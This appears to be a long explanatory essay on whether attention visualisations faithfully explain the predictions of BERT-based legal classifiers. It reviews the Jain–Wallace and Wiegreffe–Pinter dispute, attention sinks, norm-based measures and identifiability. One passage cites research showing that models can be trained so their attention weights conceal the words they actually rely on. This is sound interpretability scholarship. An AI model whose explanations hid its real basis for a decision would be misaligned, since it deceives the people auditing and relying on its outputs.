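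Savelka and Ashley discuss errors but show no pictures of them. The version with the term gave a high rank to a sentence that begins by saying that "wire communication" is defined as "an aural transfer". The sentence looks like a helpful definition but only repeats the statute, so the annotators rated it as having no value. The attention weights for this sentence might well have fallen on "is defined as" and on the quotation marks. They would then have looked as convincing as those in the three published examples, even though the prediction was wrong.

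Finally, neither study tests whether removing the highlighted words changes the prediction. Savelka and Ashley could have deleted the quotation marks around "digital musical recording" and run the model again. Their ranking score runs from 0 to 3, so even a small effect would have been visible. The equivalent test for LamBERTa would be to remove "morte" from the passage from Article 456 and see how the predicted probability of that article changes. Researchers have since run such tests on other legal models.

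### Hypotheses, errors and teaching

The pictures are still useful, because they take minutes to produce and can suggest ideas that nobody would have thought of testing. For example, an analyst who sees heavy weights on quotation marks can easily test whether the model's predictions depend on them.

Pictures may also help to uncover faulty shortcuts in a model. Savelka and Ashley's sentence-only model learned to give low grades to text with numbering, legal references and abrupt beginnings or endings, since these usually mark a quotation from a statute. This shortcut failed for "aural transfer", which has a statutory definition. The annotators rated a court's sentence quoting that definition highly, but the model did not identify it as valuable. Its ranking of the top hundred sentences for the term scored 0.53, worse than the 0.62 for a random order. Savelka and Ashley discovered the problem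 by reading the rankings. A picture with thick lines to section numbers could have raised the same suspicion earlier, and deleting the citation from the sentence would have confirmed or refuted it.

A BertViz picture without a suspicious line is less informative than a picture with one. A model can learn an unwanted pattern through attention heads the analyst did not view, so the lack of a suspicious line should not reassure anyone checking a classifier before use.

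The Italian pictures are better for teaching. They show that "successione" draws on "morte" in one passage and on "donazione" in another, so a student can see that the model builds a different vector for the same word in each context. This is one of the main differences between BERT and older methods, which gave every word a single fixed vector. A teacher can use a hand-picked example because the point doesn't depend on how the model reached a particular prediction.

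### How a later survey described the two studies

Greco and Tagarelli discuss both studies in their 2023 survey of language models in law, under the heading of post-hoc explanation, which means explaining a prediction after the model has made it. They note that the studies cover selected cases, and describe the general objective as finding the attention patterns "that most influence the final representation" of a sentence and therefore justify the model's outcome for it.

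This claim is stronger than either study's. Tagarelli and Simeri wrote about relationships between words, and their lines do not start from the final representation. Savelka and Ashley looked at the token that supplies this representation, but they claimed only some indication of what influences it. Neither pair measured which patterns had the most influence. The claim probably became stronger because it is easy to go from "these words are connected" to "this is why the model decided" when summarising a picture in a sentence. Unfamiliarity with the work can't be the reason, because Tagarelli co-wrote both the LamBERTa paper and the survey.

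Readers who know the studies only through the survey will probably get the stronger version. Similar wording is still common outside law. *Explainability in Practice* (2025), a survey covering several fields, calls attention-weight visualisation a widely adopted strategy and says it can reveal a model's reasoning for specific linguistic phenomena.

### From attention to LIME

The Italian group also used an explanation method other than attention. In *Exploring domain and task adaptation of LamBERTa models for article retrieval*, Simeri and Tagarelli (2023) built new versions of LamBERTa and used LIME to try to explain the models' predictions on individual queries. LIME scores words by removing some of them and observing how the prediction changes.

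One change was to start from an Italian BERT with further training on 3.7 GB of court documents. This often made the results worse. For the book on successions, for example, recall on court decisions fell from 0.292 to 0.246. The group had originally added legal terms to the vocabulary so that the tokeniser would keep them whole, and the other change was to leave these terms out. Without them, the original model's recall rose from 0.313 to 0.491 on experts' comments and from 0.292 to 0.351 on court decisions, but the right article appeared in the top ten for slightly fewer decisions (0.697 instead of 0.726).

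An attention display looks neater with whole legal words than with fragments, but in these results the model with more whole words was less accurate on most measures. A neat display may therefore reflect the vocabulary more than the quality of the classifier.

Simeri's doctoral thesis, *New developments in deep learning for natural language processing and explanation* (2024), presents the attention pictures and the LIME results in the same chapter. The LIME figures cover three questions in a user's own words, such as "Who can be excluded from the testament?", and each figure compares two versions of LamBERTa. These figures improve on the earlier attention pictures, which used sentences from the code, because the questions resemble what a person might ask.

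The thesis abstract distinguishes between model-level and instance-level techniques. LIME is instance-level because it explains one prediction at a time. Simeri probably counts the attention patterns as model-level, which would make them a description of how LamBERTa generally relates words. That interpretation is more modest than the survey's and fits the pictures better.

LIME scores also need testing, so they cannot serve as the correct answer for judging attention. Comparing the two would still be informative, because large disagreements would show that at least one method was misleading. However, no text appears in both sets of figures in the thesis. The attention pictures use Articles 456 and 737, and the LIME figures use the three questions.

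## Experiments on whether attention weights explain predictions

Neither legal study tested whether its classifier's predictions depended on the words with large attention weights. Other researchers had begun running such tests in 2019, on film reviews, news articles and hospital records. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) concluded that attention weights largely fail to explain predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that those experiments did not prove this.

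### The models in the early tests

Most of the early experiments used recurrent networks, an older design than BERT. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. Both pairs of researchers tested a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions and produces one vector for each word. An attention layer then uses a single set of weights, one per word, to average these vectors into one document vector, which it passes to the classifier. This is called pooling attention.

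Unlike BERT, a BiLSTM with pooling attention has only one set of weights per text, and it multiplies each word vector by its weight before passing the result to the classifier. Its weights therefore seem more likely than BERT's to explain its predictions.

### Agreement with other importance scores

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explained predictions, words with large weights should also score highly on other measures of importance. They used the gradient, as in gradient-based attribution, and leave-one-out, which measures how much the prediction changes when a word is removed.

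They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of word pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A value of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. If there are no ties, a value of 0.37 means that the two measures order about 69% of pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance.

The table shows average values for five of their seven two-label tasks. Each cell gives the value for texts with the first label, then for texts with the second.

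| Task | Attention and gradient, BiLSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Attention and gradient, no mixing of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews: negative or positive | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| News: world or business | 0.42, 0.35 | 0.35, 0.32 | 0.77, 0.75 |
| Online posts: baseball or hockey | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.05, 0.14 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Hospital records: no diabetes or diabetes | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.44, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 |
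| Hospital records: acute or chronic anaemia | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.42, 0.44 | 0.81, 0.81 |

The last column comes from a simpler model that processes each word separately before the attention layer. Its attention weights agree with the gradient much better than the BiLSTM's do. Jain and Wallace suspect that this is because the BiLSTM's vector for one word can contain information from all the others. A large weight on "was" may then apply to a vector that mostly contains information about "waste".

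Weak correlations could also come from unimportant words, whose ranking is close to random. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this and accept that the measures might still agree on the few most important words. But the same noise should affect the comparison between gradient and leave-one-out scores, and on nearly every task those two agreed with each other considerably better than either did with attention.

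### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace also expected that changing the attention weights would change the prediction. In trained models, they shuffled the weights of each text among its words 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. For many texts the change was tiny, even when one word had originally had most of the weight.

Jain and Wallace then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the predicted probability by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the new weights emphasised "was", but the model still gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. Shuffling the weights for this review changed the predicted probability by a median of 0.006.

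For example, suppose the vectors of three words would receive scores of 3, 2 and 1 if the classifier saw each of them alone. Weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 give an average score of 2, and so do weights of 0, 1 and 0. The film reviews average 179 words, so vast numbers of different weight combinations can give the same score.

The hospital records of patients with diabetes were an exception. Changing the attention weights for these records often changed the prediction, probably because a few words identify the condition almost with certainty. Jain and Wallace argue that in most other cases, a heat-map that presents certain words as responsible for the prediction is misleading. However, they concede that a trained attention layer might be unlikely ever to produce the weights their search found.

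### Removing the items with the largest weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) ran an easier test of attention. They checked only whether the weights rank the attention layer's input vectors by importance, and ignored how the network had built those vectors from words. They set one weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and ran the classification layer again. Their models sorted questions into ten topics, and film, product and business reviews into five or ten ratings.

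Removing the item with the largest weight nearly always affected the output more than removing a random item, and in most of the exceptions the two effects were nearly equal. This supports using attention as an explanation, but the effects were often small. In models that weighted whole sentences, neither removal changed the predicted label for 84% to 90% of texts, even though most texts had ten sentences or fewer. One likely reason is that texts repeat information. A question about sport, for example, may contain several sentences that are each enough to identify its topic.

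Serrano and Smith removed items in order of attention weight until the label changed. A good ranking should put the decisive items first, so that the label changes after few removals. They compared this order with a random one and with one based on how much a small change in each weight changed the probability of the predicted label.

The attention order usually needed fewer removals than the random order but more than the gradient order. Sixteen of the models mixed information between words or sentences before the final attention layer. In ten of these, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order for more than half of the test texts. In all sixteen, texts where the gradient order needed fewer removals outnumbered texts where the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1. Whatever the order, many texts needed so many removals that the list of removed words would be useless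 as an explanation.

In models that did not mix information between words, the labels changed after far fewer removals, and attention ranked the words about as well as the gradient or better. This fits the last column of Jain and Wallace's results. Both studies suggest that much of the problem arises before the attention layer, when the network mixes information from one word into the vectors of others.

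### Retraining the model instead of altering its weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter find the correlation results convincing and object mainly to the altered weights. The attention layer computes its weights from the text, and it learned to do so together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace disconnected this layer and chose new weights for each text separately. This doesn't show that any trained model would produce such weights, so Wiegreffe and Pinter do not accept them as an equally good explanation.

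Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran them on BiLSTMs, using six of Jain and Wallace's datasets. One test checks whether a task needs attention by training a model that gives every word the same weight. The F1 score fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes dataset, but only from 0.942 to 0.934 on the baseball and hockey posts. They wrote that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped the baseball and hockey posts and the news articles from the remaining tests. The baseball and hockey posts had also produced Jain and Wallace's lowest correlations, so their most striking figures come from a task in which attention hardly mattered.

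Another test measures how much attention weights vary between ordinary training runs. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values. The weights were similar across runs on single sentences from film reviews but varied widely on records of patients without diabetes, which makes the large differences that Jain and Wallace found on those records less impressive. A lawyer could therefore receive different heat-maps from two classifiers with the same design and training data. This variation doesn't prove that any of the weights are unfaithful, because the models may have learned to use different words.

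A further test imposes the BiLSTM's attention weights on a simpler network that processes each word without its context. If the weights pick out useful words, they should help this network too. The table gives the simpler network's F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
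| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The adversarial BiLSTM in the last row comes from the remaining test, which answers Wiegreffe and Pinter's own objection. They trained a second model to match the first one's predictions while moving its attention weights as far away as possible. Its training minimised

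difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention weights

where λ sets how much the second goal counts. On a scale of difference that ends at about 0.69, they obtained models with an average difference of more than 0.4 on all four datasets and practically no loss of accuracy. A properly trained model can therefore make almost the same predictions with very different attention weights. The weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found by treating each text separately, and on three of the four datasets they were worse guides than the ordinary ones.

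The simple network's scores are good evidence that ordinary attention weights are not arbitrary, since the weights favour words that carry information about the label. The scores are weaker evidence that the BiLSTM's own prediction depended on those words. On full film reviews, the adversarial model in the table had an F1 score of 0.905, yet its weights helped the simple network less than equal weights did. The adversarial model may have moved information from a word like "brilliant" into a neighbouring word's vector and given that vector the large weight. Its weights would then correctly show which vectors it used, but would mislead anyone who read them as weights on words.

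Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that earlier work has not disproved the usefulness of attention. They also caution, based on their own results, against expecting attention to provide "one true, faithful interpretation" of a model.

### Whether an explanation must be unique

Jain and Wallace argue that if a model makes the same prediction whether the attention weights fall on "waste" or on "was", neither set of weights can show which word was responsible. Wiegreffe and Pinter answer that attention offers "an explanation; not the explanation". A court may have two independent grounds for finding a violation, and an accurate account of one is still accurate if it leaves out the other. Jain and Wallace accept that one such explanation may be enough in some settings, but think that a model with several grounds should highlight them all.

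The comparison with a court fits only partly, because the word "was" is not a second ground for disliking a film. However, the model never used the alternative weights when it made its prediction. Their existence shows that the prediction alone doesn't determine the weights, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods for scoring inputs, summarises the finding the same way. The original weights may still have been relevant to the prediction.

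A researcher can test whether the highlighted text was relevant by removing it and checking whether the prediction changes. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) agrees with Wiegreffe and Pinter that an explanation need not be unique, and also runs this kind of test by removing the sentences with the largest weights. This combination seems right, because an explanation still needs to be tested even if others are possible.

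### What the explanation is for

Wiegreffe and Pinter think that whether attention weights explain a prediction depends on whether the reader wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. If the explanation only has to be plausible, the existence of alternative weights doesn't count against it, but people have to judge its plausibility. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025) argues that evaluation should focus on human assessment because very different weights can accompany the same prediction, though it doubts whether human judgement is always a good standard.

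Human assessment alone cannot tell a lawyer what a prediction depended on, for the reasons Jacovi and Goldberg give. A convincing display can be unfaithful in practice as well as in theory. Pruthi and colleagues (2019) showed in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* that developers can train models, including BERT, so that the attention weights do not reveal the words the models rely on.

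Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, ask researchers to state the goal of an explanation and its intended user. In most of the papers they discuss, the goal is to find the input words that mattered most to a prediction, and the implied user is a developer who needs a faithful explanation. They see no good reason to use attention for that purpose. Feature attribution methods are designed for it, and most of them follow the whole computation from the words to the prediction, whereas an attention weight describes only one point in that computation.

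Convenience is also a weak reason to prefer attention to gradients. Reading the weights takes one forward pass through the model, and computing a gradient adds only a backward pass and about one line of code. Bastings and Filippova find it odd that researchers test attention by comparing it with gradients when they could use the gradients directly.

A lawyer who asks why LamBERTa chose Article 456 has the same goal as a developer, so the argument also applies to legal classifiers. Bastings and Filippova allow that attention may suit other purposes. For example, one group trained a model's attention on human highlights and found that the highlighted text helped people complete a task faster.

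### Which comparison counts as the truth

The attribution methods also have problems. Bastings and Filippova point out that removing a word can make a text unlike anything in the training data, so the probability may drop even if the word was unimportant. According to *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026), integrated gradients depend on the choice of neutral input, and LIME and a common version of SHAP can give different scores on each run.

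Explanation methods also disagree with each other. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a review of the dispute, describes a study in which Neely and colleagues compared attention with LIME, integrated gradients and three similar methods. They found only slight agreement between any of the methods on a BiLSTM and on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and concluded that researchers should not judge an explanation by its agreement with others. Chaszczewicz (2023) explains in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* that judging explanations this way assumes one of the methods is already close to ideal.

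This weakens Jain and Wallace's correlation experiment, the part of their work that Wiegreffe and Pinter had accepted. A low correlation between attention and the gradient shows that the two measure different things, but not which more accurately reflects what the model did.

Removal tests are better evidence because they measure the model's behaviour directly, but they can understate the importance of repeated information. If two sentences are each enough to produce a label, removing only one has no effect, so both look unimportant. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe the same problem for attention heads. Removing groups of items, as Serrano and Smith did, reduces this problem.

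### Attention, gradients and LIME in one formula

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, avoid choosing a standard by working out mathematically what each method measures. Their model has a single layer of attention heads. As in BERT, the query of the [CLS] token determines the attention weights that matter. The model classifies a review as positive if its score is above zero. With one head, the score is

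s = α₁c₁ + α₂c₂ + α₃c₃ + …

α is a word's attention weight, and c is the number the final layer assigns to the word's value vector. An attention display shows α but not c. The numbers below are invented.

| Word | Attention weight (α) | Number from the final layer (c) | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| popular | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| but | 0.20 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| questionable | 0.30 | −2.0 | −0.60 |

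The score is −0.55, so the model classifies the text as negative, almost entirely because of "questionable". A heat-map of the attention weights would make "popular" the darkest word. In a similar real example from Lopardo and colleagues, attention ranked "popular" first and none of the other methods did. All the methods gave "questionable" a high score, but only LIME and the gradient multiplied by the input marked it as evidence for a negative label.

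The gradient for a word in this one-head model is

α × [a + (c − s) b]

where a and b are vectors that are the same for every word in the text. The first part reflects how a change in the word would alter c, and the second how it would alter the attention weight. Because α multiplies everything, a word with a weight near zero also has a gradient near zero. This explains why attention and gradients agree to some extent in simple models. The gradient also takes account of the final layer, which the attention weight ignores.

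LIME replaces words with a placeholder. For long texts in which no word occurs twice, its score for a word is approximately 1.5 times the difference between the word's contribution, αc, and the placeholder's contribution in the same position. A word with a large attention weight therefore gets a LIME score near zero if the placeholder would have contributed just as much. The choice of placeholder can affect the explanation, which is another reason not to treat LIME as ground truth.

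Each value vector in this model comes from a single word, so words cannot be mixed as they are in BiLSTMs. The attention weights still do not show whether a word counts for or against the label, or by how much. Lopardo and colleagues also trained a classifier with six layers of six heads on film reviews. For one negative review, they compared the LIME scores with the average attention weights of the first layer and found a correlation of −0.424, or 0.672 when they ignored the signs of the LIME scores. The weights seem to have reflected which words mattered but not in which direction. However, this result comes from only one review, and they did not extend their formulas to several layers.

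### Which results carry over to BERT

Of the 22 studies with experiments that Bibal and colleagues review, 7 used BERT or a close relative, and most of the others used recurrent networks. A correlation of 0.37 or a ratio of 1.6 to 1 from a recurrent network is weak evidence of the size of the problem in LEGAL-BERT. Serrano and Smith warn that self-attention and multiple heads could behave differently.

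The problem of mixed information probably applies to BERT. In both 2019 studies, attention weights were more informative when the model had not already mixed information between words. BERT does this in every layer, so the vectors that enter the last layer have already been mixed eleven times. Lopardo and colleagues' main point also applies, because attention displays leave out BERT's value vectors too.

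Bibal and colleagues describe experiments in which Vashishth and colleagues changed the attention weights of several kinds of model. The changes made little difference with pooling attention over a single text, but they made performance much worse in self-attention networks and in tasks that compare two texts. BERT uses self-attention, so the finding from shuffling experiments that models hardly need their learned weights does not prove that BERT's attention is dispensable.

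BERT can depend heavily on attention overall without depending on the head that an analyst displays. According to Kadem and Zheng, Michel and colleagues switched off BERT's 144 heads one at a time and found that most contributed very little to performance. Brunner and colleagues showed that part of a BERT attention weight may have no effect on the output, so even within one head, different weights can produce the same output.

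### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments more directly test transformers, the family of models that includes BERT. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) compares explanation methods for text classifiers by hiding parts of the input and checking the effect on the prediction. Methods based purely on attention did notably worse than the others. The study also compared attention weights, on a selection of sentences, with a SHAP-like score for how much two words jointly contribute to the output. The correlations were weak and inconsistent. They were stronger, and in more layers and heads, when the researchers replaced each weight with its gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a change in that weight. Serrano and Smith had found the same advantage for gradients in recurrent networks six years earlier.

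*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) compares a model's successes with its failures, which the two legal studies did not do. The researchers told a text-generating model not to use a particular word and measured its attention just before it answered. In the difficult cases, where most failures occurred, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average weight of 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. These averages could not be used to tell failures from successes. However, averaging over heads may have hidden differences in individual heads, and a classifier might behave differently.

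Researchers now rely less on comparing attention with other scores and more on changing the model to see what happens. Kadem and Zheng recommend forming hypotheses from attention displays and testing them by switching off heads. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) sets a stricter standard for text-generating models, under which researchers first confirm that an intervention moved attention between tokens, then test whether the model's behaviour changed in the predicted direction. An analyst who suspects that a head in LamBERTa recognises inheritance terms could apply this standard by predicting which articles will lose probability without that head, then switching it off.

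## Why a large weight within one head may carry little influence

A display of a single BERT head shows how the head divided its attention among the tokens, but the token with the largest weight often isn't the one that had the most effect on the head's output. Heads give much of their weight to separators and punctuation, which usually add very little to the output. Even for ordinary words, the effect also depends on each token's value vector, which the display leaves out. In a long text, many other sets of weights would give the same output.

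### How much attention goes to the separator

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark et al. (2019) recorded the weights of all 144 heads in BERT-base on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Most passages were 128 tokens long and had two paragraphs, each followed by a separator. If every token had received equal weight, the two separators together would have received about 1.6% of the attention. In layers 6 to 10, they received more than half. Much of the attention went to [CLS] in the early layers and to full stops and commas in the last ones.

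Clark and colleagues doubt that the separator stores a summary of its paragraph for other tokens to use. It would first have to collect information from the whole paragraph, but the separators gave more than 90% of their own attention to themselves and each other.

Individual heads suggest a different explanation. In one head in layer 8, the object of a verb usually attends to the verb. On newspaper sentences with annotated grammar, this head identified the right verb for 86.8% of objects, compared with 40.0% for always choosing the word two places to the left. Words that are not nouns have no such verb, and in this head they mostly attend to the separator. Clark and colleagues therefore suspect that attention to the separator is a "no-op", a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing.

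"What Does BERT Look At? An Analysis of BERT's Attention" tests whether attention to the separator token affects BERT's output by calculating the gradient of BERT's error at predicting hidden words with respect to each attention weight. From layer 5 onwards, the gradients for the separator's weight were very small. Changing that weight would therefore have little effect on the output, even though the separator receives the most attention in the middle layers.

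The BERT in these experiments was not fine-tuned, but Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, found the same pattern after fine-tuning BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The head they examined often put almost all its weight on separators, full stops and commas, whose value vectors were small. For some inputs it moved part of the weight to other tokens, updating only certain words.

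The amount of attention that [CLS] and the separator receive varies with the task and the kind of text. According to *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review of research on BERT, both still receive a lot after fine-tuning, but how much depends on the task. In *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT* (2022), which used program code as input, both received very little. Judgments are more like Wikipedia articles than code, but their numbering and citations make them unusual prose. An analyst should therefore measure the separator's share of attention in the legal model itself.

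### Why heads need somewhere to put unused weight

Softmax makes each row of weights sum to one, so a head cannot give every token a weight of zero, even when the text contains nothing relevant to its function. It can still produce an output close to zero by putting its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero. Researchers use the term *attention sink* for a token that attracts a disproportionate share of attention. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies and reports sinks in BERT and RoBERTa as well as in much larger text-generating models, where the sink is usually the first token.

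Experiments that change the attention formula support this explanation. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) describes models trained with attention weights that did not have to sum to one. In models with a billion parameters, a measure of sinks at the first token fell from 45.11% to 2.46%. Sinks reappeared in models that used the same kind of weights but made them sum to one.

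Another approach is to give heads an explicit way to do nothing. In *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026), this reduced the first token's share of attention from 6.0% to 0.5%. The token's value vector had been 0.42 times as long as those of later tokens on average, and this ratio rose to 0.99 once the heads no longer needed a sink. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that sinks also disappear when a gate controls each head's output, and describes sinks as a learned workaround for the lack of such a gate.

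Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that some tasks require a sink. One such task is to output the average of the preceding tokens when a trigger token appears, and zero at every other position. To do this almost perfectly, a single-layer softmax model must put nearly all its weight on the first token wherever the trigger is absent. A model whose weights need not sum to one can do the task without putting any weight on the first token. The proof covers an artificial task and models in which tokens receive information only from earlier ones, so it supports the no-op explanation for BERT but does not prove it.

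Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025), in *What are you sinking?*, argue instead that sinks are fixed reference points that help a model keep track of how tokens relate to each other. They find that in BERT this role moves from the start token in early layers to the end token in deeper ones. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that sinks keep a model from mixing too much information between tokens. On any of these accounts, the weight on a separator is unrelated to the text's legal content.

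However, some sinks contribute to the output. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) found two kinds in models that process images. One kind had very short value vectors, and setting these to zero made little difference. The other had value vectors of normal length and added much the same information to many tokens at once, so removing its contribution affected the model. Both kinds appear as the same vertical stripe in an attention display. It is an open question whether BERT's separator ever acts as the second kind in a legal classifier, and attention weights alone are not enough to settle it.

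### What this does to a picture of a judgment

Hiding the special tokens and rescaling the other weights can make a head that had almost no effect look like one that responded strongly to a legal term. The table shows two hypothetical heads processing the same passage.

| | Idle head | Active head |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the separator | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Weight on "detention" | 0.03 | 0.57 |
| Weight on all other words | 0.02 | 0.38 |
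| "Detention" after hiding the separator and rescaling | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The two pictures are identical, even though the active head gave "detention" 19 times as much weight. The separator's weight of 0.95 showed that the other head was almost switched off. Fesser and colleagues' experiments support this reading. Setting the value vector of an idle sink to zero hardly affected their image models, but taking attention away from the sink disrupted them, because the weight then had to go to tokens with ordinary values. An analyst can avoid the problem by hiding the separator without rescaling the remaining weights, so that idle heads look pale.

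Hiding the special tokens leaves the punctuation in place. A statutory list has a semicolon after every item, and a citation can contain several full stops. If a legal model resembles the one Clark and colleagues studied, these marks will receive some of the largest attention weights in its last layers. Removing them makes the visualisation easier to read, but a comma can change the meaning of a provision, so the analyst should check the value vectors of punctuation marks before treating them as noise.

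The attention row that updates [CLS] matters most for classification. In the last layer of the BERT model Clark and colleagues studied, this row was on average about as spread out as equal weights on 49 tokens. Scaling colours to the highest-weighted word would exaggerate the small differences in such a row. Fine-tuning may well make the row more concentrated, which is easy to check.

Attention between words can still reflect grammatical relations. Clark and colleagues left out [CLS] and the separator when they tested heads for these relations, which made little difference to most heads' accuracy. One head correctly linked nouns with articles and other determiners 94.3% of the time. A head in a legal model could link parties to their obligations just as reliably. This would show that the head detects the relation, but not that the prediction depends on it.

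### Weight multiplied by value

A head's output for a token is the sum

α₁f₁ + α₂f₂ + α₃f₃ + …

where α is an attention weight and f is a token's value vector after the head's output matrix has converted it back to 768 numbers. A token with a large α adds little if its f is short. The length of a vector, also called its norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. In this invented example, the token with four times the weight makes one fifth of the contribution.

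| Token | Attention weight | Length of the vector | Length of the contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| separator | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| unlawful | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.40 |

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, propose measuring the length of the vector αf instead of the weight α. They tested this on a standard BERT-base, using 992 of the Wikipedia passages from Clark and colleagues' study. The weights were again concentrated on special tokens and punctuation, but by the new measure these tokens generally contributed little.

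To find out why, they compared the weights with the lengths of the vectors. In the table, a value of −1 would mean that larger weights always went with shorter vectors, and 0 would mean that there was no relationship.

| Token | Rank correlation between weight and vector length |
|---|---|
| separator | −0.69 |
| [CLS] | −0.34 |
| commas and full stops | −0.25 |
| all other tokens | −0.06 |

The separator's large weight and short vector tend to cancel out. This is good evidence for the no-op explanation, from a different kind of measurement than the gradients Clark and colleagues used.

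The last row of the table is more favourable to attention displays. For ordinary words, the weight and the vector length are almost unrelated. Within a head, the lengths typically range from 0.78 to 1.22 times the average, far less than the twentyfold difference in the invented example. If "unlawful" has twice the weight of "detention", variation of this size will not reverse their order. It can if the weights are 0.10 and 0.08, because 0.10 × 0.78 is 0.078 and 0.08 × 1.22 is 0.098. A display of one head is therefore a reasonable guide to large differences between ordinary words, but not to small ones. Some heads vary more, and in the most variable one the longest vector was about 13 times as long as the shortest.

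Kobayashi and colleagues also found that rarer words had longer vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75, while the correlation between rarity and attention weight was only 0.06. BERT seems to reduce the influence of common words mainly through their value vectors. An attention display doesn't show vector length, so equal weights on "the" and "custody" would probably understate the contribution of "custody". The pattern could differ in LEGAL-BERT, because words like "court" are far more common in its training text than in Wikipedia.

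In a German-to-English translation model, the method was also better than attention weights at finding which German word each English word came from. Matches based on αf were closer to those of human annotators.

But length is an incomplete measure of influence because it leaves out direction. Suppose three tokens contribute (3, 0), (−3, 0) and (0, 1). The first two contributions are the longest, but they cancel out, so the head's output, (0, 1), comes entirely from the third. A long contribution can also leave the label unchanged if its direction has no effect on the rest of the model's computation. Measuring length corrects the most obvious error in attention displays, but an analyst who wants to know why LamBERTa predicted Article 456 would still have to work out how the contributions affected that label.

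### Different weights with exactly the same output

Different attention weights can give a head the same output. If the value vectors of three tokens are the single numbers 1, 2 and 3, weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 average them to 2, and so do weights of 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49. A display would show the middle token as the darkest with the first set of weights and almost white with the second.

The middle token also has no effect if it is missing. Removing it from the first set and rescaling the other weights gives 0.5 and 0.5, so the output is still 2. Removing the first token, which has a weight of only 0.2, changes the output to 2.25. In general, removing a token with weight α and value v from a head with output o changes the output by

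α (o − v) / (1 − α)

The effect is zero whenever the token's value equals the weighted average of all the values, however large its weight. Kobayashi and colleagues' measure does not detect this either, since it gives the middle token a score of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, the highest of the three.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, derived a general result about how far weights can change without affecting the output. Take one row of 512 weights and change each weight by an amount δ, which can be positive or negative. Each value vector v has 64 numbers. The head's output stays the same if

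δ₁v₁ + δ₂v₂ + … + δ₅₁₂v₅₁₂ = 0

This gives 64 equations, one for each position in the vectors. The changes must also sum to zero so that the weights still sum to one, which adds a 65th equation. With 512 unknowns, at least 512 − 65 = 447 independent directions of change remain, and more if some of the equations are redundant.

Every softmax weight is above zero, so a small enough change in any of the directions leaves no weight negative. How far the weights can move depends on the row. If almost all the weight is on one token, there may be very little room.

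The attention weights affect the rest of the model only through the head's output, so the prediction also stays exactly the same, whereas the adversarial weights in recurrent models kept it only nearly the same. At least 447 of the 511 independent ways to change a row without changing its sum, or 87%, have no effect on the output.

The problem grows with the length of the text. For 65 tokens or fewer, the formula no longer guarantees that the weights can change without changing the head's output. The case-law sentences that Savelka and Ashley graded average about 64 tokens, so this objection does little to undermine their visualisations. It is much stronger for an ECtHR case that fills all 512 positions.

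### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues split each row of attention weights into two parts. One part gives zero when multiplied by the value vectors, so the head's output comes entirely from the other part, which they call effective attention.

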